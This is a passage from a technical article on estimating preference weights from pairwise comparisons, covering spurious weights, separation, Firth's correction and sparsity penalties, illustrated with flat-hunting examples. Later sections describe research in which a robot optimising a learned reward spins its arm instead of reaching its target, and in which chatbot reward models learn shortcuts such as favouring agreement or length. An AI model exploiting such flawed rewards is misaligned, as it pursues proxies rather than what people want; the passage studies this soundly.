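where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. To find the typical largest weight, we set this to one half. Each weight must then stay below $m$ with probability $0.5^{1/17} = 0.960$. A normal variable stays within 2.05 standard deviations of its mean with that probability, so $m = 2.05 \times 0.233 = 0.48$.

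The largest spurious weight is therefore typically about as large as the true weight on daylight. The learned weight on daylight also has an error, and in nearly half of such surveys some irrelevant feature gets a larger weight than daylight. This largest spurious weight grows slowly with the number of irrelevant features. With 100 of them, it would typically be 2.7 standard errors instead of 2.05.

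A conventional significance test does not solve the problem. At the 5% level, a weight passes if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means larger than 0.46. Each irrelevant feature fails the test with probability 0.95, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{17} = 1 - 0.418 = 0.58$$

More comparisons do not lower this 58%, because the threshold shrinks along with the weights. After 10,000 comparisons, a spurious weight of 0.05 would pass the test. A weight that small would matter little when choosing a flat, but it would still mislead someone who wants to know what the person cares about, unless the test adjusts for the number of features.

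### When some weights explain every answer

With few enough answers, chance can produce a perfect fit. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) distinguishes three cases. In complete separation, some set of weights gives the preferred option the higher reward in every pair. In quasi-complete separation, some set of weights never gives the preferred option the lower reward, but gives both options exactly the same reward in a few pairs. In the remaining case, called overlap, every set of weights gets at least one answer wrong. The maximum-likelihood estimate is finite only when the data overlap.

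How easily a perfect fit arises by chance follows from a formula that the engineer Thomas Cover published in 1965. There are $2^n$ possible records of answers to $n$ pairs. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, writes out Cover's count of those that some set of $d$ weights reproduces perfectly:

$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

The only condition is that any $d$ or fewer of the feature differences are linearly independent.

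The proof adds one pair at a time. If some weights reproduce a record of $n$ answers, then at least one answer to the new pair gives a longer record that some weights also reproduce. Both answers do if some of the weights that fit the original record score the new pair as an exact tie, since a tiny change to those weights can break the tie either way. Requiring a tie removes one degree of freedom, so both answers are possible for $C(n, d-1)$ of the original records. Therefore $C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d-1)$, and repeating this step back to a single pair gives the formula.

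If the person tosses a coin for every answer, all $2^n$ records are equally likely. Dividing the count by $2^n$ gives the chance of a perfect fit, which equals the chance of at most $d-1$ heads in $n-1$ tosses. With 20 features and 40 answers, this is the chance of at most 19 heads in 39 tosses, which is exactly one half because 20 or more heads is equally likely. With 20 features, the chance is 97% for 30 answers, 8% for 50 and less than one in a billion for 100.

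Cover (1964) also shows, in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, that a perfect fit to random answers lasts, on average, for two answers per weight, or 40 answers for the flats. A perfect fit to 30 or 40 answers is thus no evidence that the person has any preferences. Such a fit also predicts little about new pairs. By Cover's method of counting, if some weights fit 40 random answers perfectly, there is a 75% chance that the perfectly fitting weights disagree about which flat in a new pair is better.

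For answers that follow real preferences, Candès and Sur prove that in large problems a finite estimate exists if the ratio of features to comparisons is below a threshold. The threshold is one half when the answers are coin tosses, as in Cover's result, and falls towards zero as the person's preferences become clearer. For the flats it is about 0.4, which gives the figure of roughly 50 comparisons in the previous section. Above the threshold, the weights that fit the answers perfectly normally include nonzero weights on irrelevant features, and these grow without limit along with the true ones.

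### Why the weights come out too large

The data on 100 pairs of flats will rarely be separated, but a milder form of the same problem still makes all the weights too large. The length of the weight vector measures how consistent the person is, and the person looks more consistent than they are because the fit treats some of the noise as preference.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, measured this in simulations with 4,000 observations and 800 features. That is five observations per feature, the same as for the flats, and many analysts consider it safe. The fitted weights were scattered around 1.5 times the true ones. The weights on irrelevant features had a standard deviation of 4.75 in the simulation's units, compared with 2.66 from the usual formula. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit with and without a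 feature, wrongly found 10.8% of the irrelevant features significant at the 5% level. At the 0.01% level, it did so almost 14 times as often as it should. With ten observations per feature, the weights were still 17% too large.

Their theory reduces the problem to three equations with three unknowns, including the factor by which the weights are too large. The solution depends only on the ratio of features to observations and on the standard deviation of the margin. That standard deviation was 2.24 in the simulations and is 1.37 for the flats, so the flats should be less affected. Solving the equations for the flats gives a factor of about 1.3 and a standard error of about 0.35 for each irrelevant weight. These values are approximate because the theory describes problems with many more than 20 features.

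The 0.23 is therefore optimistic for 100 answers. With the corrected values, the learned weight on daylight is centred on 0.67 and the largest spurious weight is typically 0.73. About 9% of irrelevant features would pass a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level, and the chance that at least one of the 17 passes rises from 58% to about 80%. The inflated weights also make predictions overconfident, raising the probability for the pair with margin 1.8 from 0.86 to about 0.92.

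Sur and Candès propose correcting the estimates by dividing them by the factor. This requires the standard deviation of the true margin, which is unknown. They estimate it by fitting smaller and smaller random subsets of the data until some set of weights explains every answer. The clearer the preferences, the earlier this happens. With 4,000 observations there is plenty of data to discard, but with 100 the result would be rough.

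### Firth's correction

An older remedy works even when the data are separated. In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed adding a term to the log-likelihood:

$$\ell^*(w) = \ell(w) + \frac12 \log\det\left(\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the weights $w$ assign to the first option of pair $i$. The matrix in brackets is the Fisher information of the whole survey. Its determinant is largest when all weights are zero, which makes every probability one half. As the weights grow without bound, the determinant falls towards zero and its logarithm towards minus infinity, so the extra term outweighs any improvement in fit.

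Suppose someone compares ten pairs of flats, where the two flats in each pair differ only by one unit of daylight, and picks the brighter flat every time. The maximum-likelihood weight on daylight is then infinite. Firth's term is equivalent to adding half an answer for each side, so the odds become 10.5 to 0.5 and the weight is log 21, or 3.04.

Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that Firth's correction always gives finite estimates if the feature differences vary in every direction. In their basketball example, the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games early in the 2014–15 season, so the Bradley–Terry estimate of their strength was minus infinity. Standard software reported −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. Taken at face value, these numbers provide no evidence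 that Philadelphia was weaker than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. Firth's correction gave a finite estimate and a finite standard error.

The correction also does well when there are many features. In experiments by Sur and Candès, cited by Kosmidis and Firth, it performed about as well as the newer method and much better than maximum likelihood. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that the newer method does not apply where maximum likelihood has no finite estimate, as is the case for someone with 30 answers about flats.

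However, Firth's correction does not identify which features are irrelevant. It removes most of the bias in the estimated weights, but spurious weights are already unbiased, because they are as likely to be positive as negative and average zero over many surveys. The correction usually shrinks these weights without setting any of them to zero. A given set of pairs also allows only finitely many records of answers, so the corrected estimates and their standard errors have an upper limit. Kosmidis and Firth point out that if the true weights are large enough, the usual confidence intervals will never contain them.

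### What happens when only large weights are kept

Dropping every feature whose weight is not significant removes most of the 17 spurious weights, but it leaves the remaining weights too large in magnitude on average. This is because a feature is more likely to be kept when its error happens to push its weight away from zero. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse.

The next table shows the effect for the flats with a 5% test. It uses the large-sample standard errors, without the inflation that Sur and Candès describe.

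| Feature | True weight (size) | Chance of being kept | Average learned size if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1.0 | 95% | 1.03 |
| Rent | 0.8 | 87% | 0.86 |
| Daylight | 0.5 | 55% | 0.67 |
| Each irrelevant feature | 0 | 5% | 0.54 |

Floor area is barely affected, because it nearly always passes the test. Daylight passes only about half the time, and when it does, its weight is a third too large on average. An irrelevant feature that passes has an average weight of 0.54, which is more than daylight's true weight, so readers can't tell from its size that it is spurious. Keeping the three largest weights instead of using a test would identify the right three features in only about half of all surveys.

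Refitting the selected features to the same 100 answers doesn't help much, because the coincidences that got them selected are still in the data. Fitting them to a new set of comparisons would avoid exaggerating their weights, apart from the ordinary small-sample bias. If someone is willing to give only 100 answers, this means using some of the answers to choose the features and the rest to estimate the weights, which makes both steps less precise.

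### How fast spurious weights shrink

Spurious weights that arise only by chance shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, like any other sampling error. For the flats, the largest spurious weight is typically 0.48 after 100 comparisons, 0.20 after 550, 0.10 after 2,500 and 0.05 after 10,000. More comparisons also remove the inflation caused by having too few answers per feature.

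Moya and colleagues came close to testing this in a simulation. They generated answers from five relevant features, added five spurious ones, and fitted the weights to between 200 and 50,000 comparisons. As expected, the distance between the fitted weights and those that unlimited data would give fell as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. This distance covers all ten weights, so it does not show how much of the error was on the spurious features.

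Another important difference is that the simulation's spurious features had a built-in correlation of 0.75 with what determined the answers, while those of the flats have only chance correlations. Moya and colleagues tested the learned weights on pairs in which the sign of that correlation was reversed. Accuracy stayed slightly below random guessing, even after 50,000 comparisons.

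## When does more data fail to remove a spurious weight?

Suppose one of the 17 irrelevant features is the number of photos in a flat's advertisement. Photos make no difference to how much the person would enjoy living there, so their true weight is zero. But they sway the person's answers as much as a feature with a weight of 0.3 would. As comparisons accumulate, the learned weight on photos settles at 0.3. After 100 comparisons its standard error is 0.23, so nobody could tell it apart from the chance weights in the previous section. After 10,000 comparisons the standard error is 0.02, so the 0.3 looks like a firmly established preference.

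The error in a learned weight therefore has two parts. The maximum-likelihood estimate approaches a limit as comparisons of the same kind accumulate. The sampling error is the distance from the estimate to that limit, and the persistent error is the distance from the limit to the true weight. For photos, the average squared error after $n$ comparisons is about $0.3^2 + 5.4/n$. The typical error, which is the square root of this, is 0.38 after 100 comparisons and 0.30 after 10,000, a reduction of only about a fifth.

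### Missing and badly measured features

A spurious weight can also persist when the person responds only to what they care about, if one of those features wasn't recorded. Suppose, for this section only, that higher flats tend to be brighter, with a correlation of 0.6 between the differences in storey and in daylight, and that nobody recorded daylight. Storey is then the best available predictor of daylight, so its weight approaches roughly 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The actual limit is slightly lower, about 0.29, because the part of daylight that storey doesn't predict acts as extra noise and slightly shrinks all the weights.

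Measuring daylight badly causes a milder version of the same problem. If recorded daylight correlates at 0.7 with real daylight, its weight approaches 0.27 as data is added, and the weight on storey approaches 0.18. Each feature is partial evidence of how bright the flat is, so the best prediction uses both. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the person likes living high up, although that person would be just as happy in an equally bright flat on the ground floor.

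### The two terms in Theorem 4.1

Moya and colleagues argue that such weights are the normal outcome of learning from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their analysis starts from the small-margin formula in the previous section, $\hat w = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average difference between preferred and rejected options. They call it the linearised equilibrium, because it follows from replacing $1-\sigma(t)$ with $\tfrac12 - \tfrac t4$ in the condition for the maximum. They then split the features into relevant ones, marked $c$ for "causal", and irrelevant ones, marked $s$ for "spurious", and solve for the weights on the irrelevant features:

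$$\hat w_s = 2\,\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\Big[\big(I + \Sigma_{sc}S^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\big)\mu_s \;-\; \Sigma_{sc}S^{-1}\mu_c\Big], \qquad S = \Sigma_{cc}-\Sigma_{cs}\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\Sigma_{sc}$$

The term with $\mu_s$ is the mean bias, which is nonzero when the preferred options have more (or less) of the irrelevant features on average than the rejected ones. The term with $\mu_c$ is the correlation leakage, which is nonzero when irrelevant features vary together with relevant ones. By Theorem 4.1, if the covariance matrix is invertible and either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{sc}$ is nonzero, the spurious weights are nonzero for all combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ except a set of measure zero, on which the two terms cancel exactly.

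### When the two terms cancel

The exceptional set sounds negligible, but it contains the most common model of how people answer. Write $d$ for the difference between the first and the second flat, and $s$ for the answer, which is $+1$ or $-1$. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights $w$, the average of $s$ for a given pair is $2\sigma(w^\top d)-1$, which is about $w^\top d/2$ when margins are small. The average difference between preferred and rejected flats is then

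$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[s\,d] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[d\,d^\top]\,w = \tfrac12\,\Sigma\,w$$

Substituting this into $\hat w = 2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ gives $\hat w = w$. If the true weights on the irrelevant features are zero, the learned weights on them are also zero, even if those features correlate strongly with the relevant ones.

The number of rooms has a correlation of 0.9 with floor area. In the small-margin approximation, preferred flats are on average 0.5 units larger than rejected ones and have 0.45 units more rooms, purely because larger flats have more rooms. The mean bias contributes $2 \times 0.45/0.19 = 4.7$ to the weight on rooms, and the correlation leakage contributes $-2 \times 0.9 \times 0.5/0.19 = -4.7$. These two large contributions cancel, so the weight on rooms is zero.

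The general formula simplifies to

$$\hat w_s = 2\,\big(\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}\big)^{-1}\big(\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c\big)$$

The last bracket compares how much more of an irrelevant feature the preferred options have with how much more we would expect from the relevant features alone. A spurious weight persists only if these amounts differ. Neither a mean bias nor a correlation is enough to make it persist. If preferred flats were 0.5 units larger but had no more rooms on average, the leakage term alone would give rooms a weight of −4.7. That weight would be sensible, since people who choose larger flats without getting more rooms must be avoiding rooms.

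The cancellation doesn't depend on small margins. If the model is right, maximum likelihood with the full logistic curve recovers the true weights exactly, given unlimited data and an invertible covariance matrix. For the flats, whose differences are normally distributed, $\mu$ is $0.37\,\Sigma w$ instead of $0.5\,\Sigma w$. Even the linearised formula therefore gets the ratios between the weights right, though it makes each weight about a quarter too small.

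Theorem 4.1 is correct for arbitrary averages and covariances, but it can't be applied to all data with correlated features, because the way people answer links $\mu$ to $\Sigma$. For normally distributed differences, the two terms cancel even when the answers perfectly match the true quality of the options. For the spurious weight to remain, something else has to go wrong, such as a missing feature or a person who responds to the irrelevant one. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), a blog post about the work, therefore goes too far when it states, in a reply to a comment, that the weight remains even with perfectly matching answers.

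### What goes wrong in the simulations

The simulations by Moya and colleagues contain several such causes.

| Simulation | How the answers arise | What prevents cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no choice model | Average and covariance of the differences set separately | Nothing links $\mu$ to $\Sigma$ |
| Linear, all features | Bradley–Terry model with weight on the spurious features | The simulated person responds to them |
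| Linear, relevant features only | Bradley–Terry model, with correlated spurious features | Nothing, in the long run |
| Neural network | Answers follow a hidden quality | The relevant features measure quality with noise |

In the third simulation, which is the direct test, the spurious weights rose above the predicted level and then drifted down, but were still too high after 15,000 training steps. Slow convergence would produce this pattern. When training starts from zero, the weights first move in proportion to $\mu$, so rooms would initially gain 0.45 for every 0.5 that floor area gains. Later steps shift weight from rooms to floor area, but with a correlation of 0.9 this shift is 19 times slower than the initial growth of the two weights together. Stopping early can therefore leave a spurious weight that has no basis in either the answers or the model.

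In Moya and colleagues' neural-network simulation, the simulated person cares only about a hidden quality. Ten relevant features each measure this quality with noise of standard deviation 1, so together they determine it to within about 0.32. A shortcut feature equals six times the quality plus noise of standard deviation 0.15, so it alone determines quality to within 0.025. A fixed random network mixes all the features before the learner sees them. When the researchers reversed the relation between the spurious features and quality, accuracy was about 25%, half of what guessing would achieve, and it stayed there as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

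This is strong evidence that more data can fail to help, but the cause is bad measurement. During training, the shortcut is the better predictor of quality, and an ideal forecaster would rely on it almost entirely. Adding another 100,000 pairs did not help, but measuring quality better would have.

### Shift error and estimation error

Whether a persistent spurious weight does any harm depends on where we use it. Let $P$ be the setting in which people gave their answers and $Q$ the setting in which we apply the weights. Let $J_Q(w)$ be the average log-likelihood of an answer in the new setting, $w_Q$ the weights that maximise it, and $w_P$ the weights that unlimited data from the old setting would give. Theorem 5.3 starts from the identity

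$$J_Q(w_Q) - J_Q(\hat w) = \underbrace{J_Q(w_Q) - J_Q(w_P)}_{\text{shift error}} + \underbrace{J_Q(w_P) - J_Q(\hat w)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The estimation error comes from having few comparisons. Moya and colleagues bound it by $G\,\Gamma_n + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\Gamma_n^2$, where, for an ordinary reward model,

$$\Gamma_n = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{n}} + B\sqrt{\lambda}$$

Here $d$ is again the number of features and $\delta$ the risk that the bound fails. $G$ measures how steeply $J_Q$ slopes at $w_P$, and $\kappa$ measures how the curvature of the log-likelihood differs between the two settings. The first part of $\Gamma_n$ falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, $n$. The second part comes from a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, where the weight vector has length at most $B$. The shift error does not contain $n$, so more comparisons from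 the old setting cannot reduce it.

The flats with unrecorded daylight illustrate the shift error. The weights come from unlimited comparisons in a city where higher flats are brighter, and the next table gives their ordering error in three different cities.

| | Higher flats are brighter (correlation 0.6) | Storey and daylight are unrelated | Higher flats are darker (correlation −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
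| Weight on storey as learned | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| Storey left out | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The weight on storey improves predictions in the original city and would raise held-out accuracy there. It becomes harmful only when the relation between storey and daylight changes. Moya and colleagues reach the same conclusion for small margins. If the average differences in the relevant features stay the same, the loss depends on the spurious weights multiplied by the change in the average differences in the irrelevant features.

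The shift error in the theorem can be zero. This happens if all relevant features are in the model and people in both cities answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, because the true weights are then the best weights in both cities.

### Features that never vary apart

The cancellation argument also requires an invertible covariance matrix. In another simulation, Moya and colleagues compare a small set of items using true weights of −1.0, 0.1 and 0.05 on three relevant features. In every pair of items, the spurious feature differs by exactly as much as the second relevant feature. As with the duplicate feature in the first section, the answers then determine only the sum of the two weights, 0.1, no matter how many answers are collected. A fit that starts from zero gives each of these two features a weight of 0.05.

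Features that are almost perfectly correlated are a borderline case. With a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the estimated weight is 50 times what it would be for independent features, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 27,000 comparisons of flats instead of 550. This is still sampling error, so enough data would eventually remove it, but nobody will answer that many questions.

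### Penalties that spread the weight

Analysts often add a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to keep the estimates finite and stable. This penalty is smaller for two medium-sized weights than for one large weight. When features correlate, it therefore shifts some weight from a relevant feature to an irrelevant one, even if the answers contain enough information to separate their effects.

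In the floor area and rooms example, the correlation is again 0.9 and the true weights are 1 and 0. If the penalty per comparison is 0.025 times the sum of the squared weights, the learned weights approach 0.62 for floor area and 0.29 for rooms in the small-margin approximation. More comparisons do not remove this spurious weight on rooms. If the analyst instead fixes the total penalty at its value for 100 comparisons, its influence fades as data accumulate, and the expected weight on rooms is only 0.01 after 10,000 comparisons. Whether the error persists therefore depends on how the software scales the penalty with the number of comparisons.

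A limit on the length of the weight vector has a similar effect. It may explain why, in the simulation at the end of the previous section, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed just below one half even though the answers depended only on the relevant features. Moya and colleagues attribute this to shift error, but the cancellation argument implies there should have been none. They had also limited the length of the weight vector to 1. If each spurious feature correlates with the simulated person's overall reward, five of them together can stand in for it with a short weight vector, and the limit could push accuracy below one half. If each correlates with only one relevant feature, however, the limit alone could not explain the result.

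### A wrong model of how people choose

If the feature differences are normally distributed, fitting a logistic curve to answers that follow a different curve does not by itself create spurious weights. In the early 1980s the statistician David Brillinger showed for a broad class of models that $\mathbb{E}[s\,d]$ is then proportional to $\Sigma w$, provided that the answer depends on the features only through the margin. If the person looking for a flat answered at random one time in ten, all the learned weights would shrink, but those on irrelevant features would still approach zero with more data.

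More data does not remove a spurious weight when the reward model has the wrong form. Suppose a person rejects every flat above a certain rent. A model that is linear in rent cannot represent this limit, so any feature common among flats above it, such as a concierge, improves the prediction and receives a negative weight.

The usual model in robotics is that people prefer whichever short sequence of movements has the higher total reward. W. Bradley Knox and his co-authors proposed in 2022 that people respond instead to regret, which is how far a sequence falls short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose two cars have covered the same distance, but one has turned into a dead end. Their rewards so far are equal, yet most people would prefer the other car. A learner based on total reward has to attribute this preference to some feature of the road. Knox and his co-authors proved that their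 model can identify a reward equivalent to the true one in cases where the usual model cannot, and found that it predicted people's choices better in a simple driving game.

The error a slightly wrong model causes depends on the data. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that small departures from the assumed human behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they also found conditions under which the error is at most proportional to the departure. Likewise, in the formula for rooms, a small departure can produce a large error when rooms and floor area are highly correlated. If preferred flats have 0.02 units more rooms than their floor area accounts for, rooms get a weight of 0.21 at a correlation of 0.9 and 2.0 at a correlation of 0.99.

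### Accurate predictions and failed robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a robot acts on a learned reward. It used simulated tasks with a known true reward. In Reacher, one of the three main tasks, a two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm.

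To obtain movements of varying quality, they trained an expert on the true reward and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to label every comparison, so the labels contained no errors. They trained a neural network on these labels to predict reward, and used reinforcement learning for a million steps to find behaviour that maximised the predicted reward. For comparison, they ran the same kind of search with the true reward. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, and the test comparisons came from separate movements.

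| Task | Test accuracy, largest set | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 comparisons | Success, 52,326 comparisons | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward for Reacher ordered nearly all test pairs correctly, but the arm that maximised it folded up and spun as fast as it could. This behaviour scored 45.0 on the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for behaviour optimised for the true reward, so the search had worked. In the training data, fast movements were weakly correlated with high rewards, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. That weight hardly affected the scores of ordinary movements, but it dominated once the arm spun far faster than in any training example. Similarly, an architect who could design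 any flat to maximise a learned reward would build an extremely tall tower even if the weight on storey were only 0.05.

Tien and colleagues then removed the features that do not affect the true reward. In Reacher these were the joint angles, joint speeds and target position, while the distance from fingertip to target remained. Performance improved drastically, although test accuracy rose only slightly. Performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features left in. In Feeding, removing irrelevant features brought no benefit, because the main error concerned a relevant one. Most training movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network rewarded moving the spoon further in that direction instead of reducing its distance to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

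Leaving out a relevant feature did even more damage. In a separate Feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the learned reward included information about the food, and 4% of the time when it did not. In the second case, the robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information harmed reward learning rather than control of the arm.

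The evidence that more data would not have helped is weaker than it looks, because the comparisons came from few movements. The 52,326 comparisons in the largest set are all the possible pairs of just 324 movements, and the 780 in the smallest are all the pairs of 40. The largest set therefore has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but only about eight times as many movements. More varied movements, including some fast spinning that misses the target, might have corrected the reward for Reacher. In another task, where a simulated runner's true reward depends mostly on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons. The experiments do show that a learned reward can be highly accurate on similar pairs and still be unsafe to maximise.

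### Shortcuts in language models

Reward models for chatbots face the same problem with features such as length and tone. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call such features shortcuts when they raise the learned reward without making an answer better. If the preferred answers in the training data mostly agree with the user, for example, a reward model can learn to favour agreement and then rank a correct but disagreeing answer too low. It can also learn to favour length, either because the judges like length for its own sake or because better answers happen to be longer and the model measures quality badly. More data from the same source would not remove the weight in either case.

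Moya and colleagues built a controlled version using hotel descriptions. True quality depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. In the training data, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with quality. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on 5,000 comparisons. It chose the better hotel 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The model had also learned something about quality, since it still did better than chance when the correlation was reversed.

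The effect of spurious patterns in training data varies between tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, 2025) compared three training methods, including two based on preferences, on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. Performance often, but not always, got worse when spurious patterns affected 90% of the training data instead of 10%.

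Ye and colleagues try to remove several shortcuts at once, partly by penalising any correlation between the learned reward and listed shortcut features, such as length. Their full method improved accuracy on preference data unlike the training data. But a correct reward can correlate with an irrelevant feature. In the city where higher flats are brighter, the person's true reward has a correlation of 0.22 with storey because they like daylight. Forcing this correlation to zero would give storey a weight of −0.3 and steer the person away from high flats they would have enjoyed.

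## How much do sparsity penalties and prior knowledge help?

If we knew in advance that only floor area, rent and daylight mattered to the person looking for a flat, we could fit three weights instead of 20. The Euclidean error after 100 answers would be 0.45 instead of 1.06. To get the same error with all 20 weights, we would need about 550 answers. We rarely know which features matter, but we may know that only a few do, or that nobody prefers a higher rent.

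Knowledge of this general kind mostly reduces sampling error. Assuming that few features matter does not help us recognise a persistent spurious weight, such as the 0.3 on photos.

### Three ways to charge for weights

A penalty is an amount that we subtract from the log-likelihood and that grows with the weights. The L1 penalty charges for the sum of their absolute values, the ridge penalty for the sum of their squares, and the L0 penalty for the number of nonzero weights:

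$$\ell(w) - \lambda\sum_j |w_j|, \qquad \ell(w) - \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_j w_j^2, \qquad \ell(w) - c\,\cdot\#\{j: w_j \ne 0\}$$

Here $\lambda$, $\rho$ and $c$ set the strength of each penalty. Instead of charging for nonzero weights, we can also simply limit their number.

The difference is easiest to see with a single weight. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola, $-\tfrac{I}{2}(w-\hat w)^2$, where $\hat w$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and $I$ the information in the answers. For 100 answers about flats, $I$ is about 18.4. The penalised estimates are then

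$$w_{\text{L1}} = \operatorname{sign}(\hat w)\,\max\!\Big(|\hat w| - \frac{\lambda}{I},\,0\Big), \qquad w_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{I}{I+\rho}\,\hat w$$

while the L0 penalty leaves $\hat w$ unchanged if it is larger in size than $\sqrt{2c/I}$ and otherwise sets it to zero. The next table uses $\lambda = 5$, $\rho = 18.4$ and $c = 0.68$.

| Maximum-likelihood weight | L1 | Ridge | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
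| 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

Suppose storey has a maximum-likelihood weight of 0.2. At a weight of zero, the log-likelihood rises with a slope of 18.4 × 0.2 = 3.7. The L1 penalty rises with a slope of 5 even for very small weights, which outweighs the gain in likelihood, so the weight stays at zero. The ridge penalty has a slope of $\rho w$, which is zero at $w = 0$, so a small step away from zero adds almost no penalty and the weight settles at 0.1.

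In *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008) show the same contrast in data on 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. Gradually relaxing the ridge penalty made all ten weights nonzero at once, while relaxing the L1 penalty made them nonzero one at a time.

Both penalties have a Bayesian interpretation. The ridge estimate is the most probable set of weights if we believed, before seeing any answers, that each weight came from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\rho$. In the table, this prior has a standard deviation of 0.23, the same as the standard error, which is why the ridge penalty halves each weight. The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. We can guess its width or estimate it from other people's answers.

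Neither prior makes a weight likely to be exactly zero. Under the Laplace prior, a weight's most probable value given the data can be zero, but its posterior mean almost never is. A prior that gives exactly zero a positive probability better represents the belief that most features are irrelevant, and it is closer to the L0 penalty.

The table shows estimates of how much each method helps for the flats. We used large-sample approximations and gave each penalty the strength that works best for this person, which nobody would know in practice.

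| Method, 100 comparisons | Euclidean error | Ordering error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, 20 features | 1.06 | 20% |
| Ridge | 0.84 | 20% |
| L1 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Maximum likelihood, the right three features | 0.45 | 10% |

With independent features, ridge shrinks all weights by about the same factor, so it does not improve the ordering. The L1 penalty roughly halves the squared Euclidean error, about the same effect as doubling the number of answers. The remaining gap to 0.45 comes from not knowing which features matter.

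### How much sparsity can save in theory

If only $k$ of the $d$ weights are nonzero, Yao and colleagues prove that the best possible rate for the squared covariance-weighted error is

$$\frac{k}{n}\,\log\frac{d}{k}$$

instead of $d/n$. For the flats, $k\log(d/k)$ is 3 × log(20/3) = 5.7, compared with 20. If the constants in front were equal, 100 answers would be as good as 350 without sparsity. (The lower limit formally requires that at most an eighth of the features matter, which the flats narrowly miss.)

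The logarithm arises because the method has to find the right features. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features out of 20, and identifying the right set takes about ten bits of information, so it takes at least ten answers and usually many more because of the noise. Yao and colleagues prove the lower limit by constructing a large family of sparse weight vectors that are clearly different from each other but make the observed answers almost equally probable, so any method must confuse some of them.

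Maximum likelihood with at most $k$ nonzero weights achieves this rate. For the flats, that means fitting all 1,140 sets of three features and keeping the best, which is quick on a computer. With 92 relevant features out of 2,048, however, there would be more than $10^{160}$ sets to fit. The L1 penalty avoids this search and doesn't require knowing $k$. Yao and colleagues prove a fast rate for it under a condition on the features, and a slow rate without that condition.

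| | Rate for the squared error | Flats, 100 comparisons | Flats, 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sparsity assumed | $d/n$ | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| Best possible with sparsity | $(k/n)\log(d/k)$ | 0.057 | 0.0006 |
| L1, fast rate | $(k/n)\log d$ | 0.090 | 0.0009 |
| L1, slow rate | $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$ | 0.30 | 0.030 |

Ignoring constants, the slow rate is better than $d/n$ for the flats only with fewer than about 44 comparisons. With so few answers, the maximum-likelihood estimate often doesn't exist, so even a weak guarantee is useful. The slow rate depends on the sum of the absolute weights, not directly on how many are nonzero, so having many small weights doesn't necessarily make it worse.

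The fast rate needs the restricted eigenvalue condition. Roughly, any mistake in the weights that falls mainly on a few features must noticeably change the margins of the pairs in the data. In Yao and colleagues' version, the average squared change in the margin must be at least half the squared length of the mistake. Shifting weight from floor area to the number of rooms violates this if the two have a correlation of 0.9, because the average squared change is then only 0.1 times the squared length.

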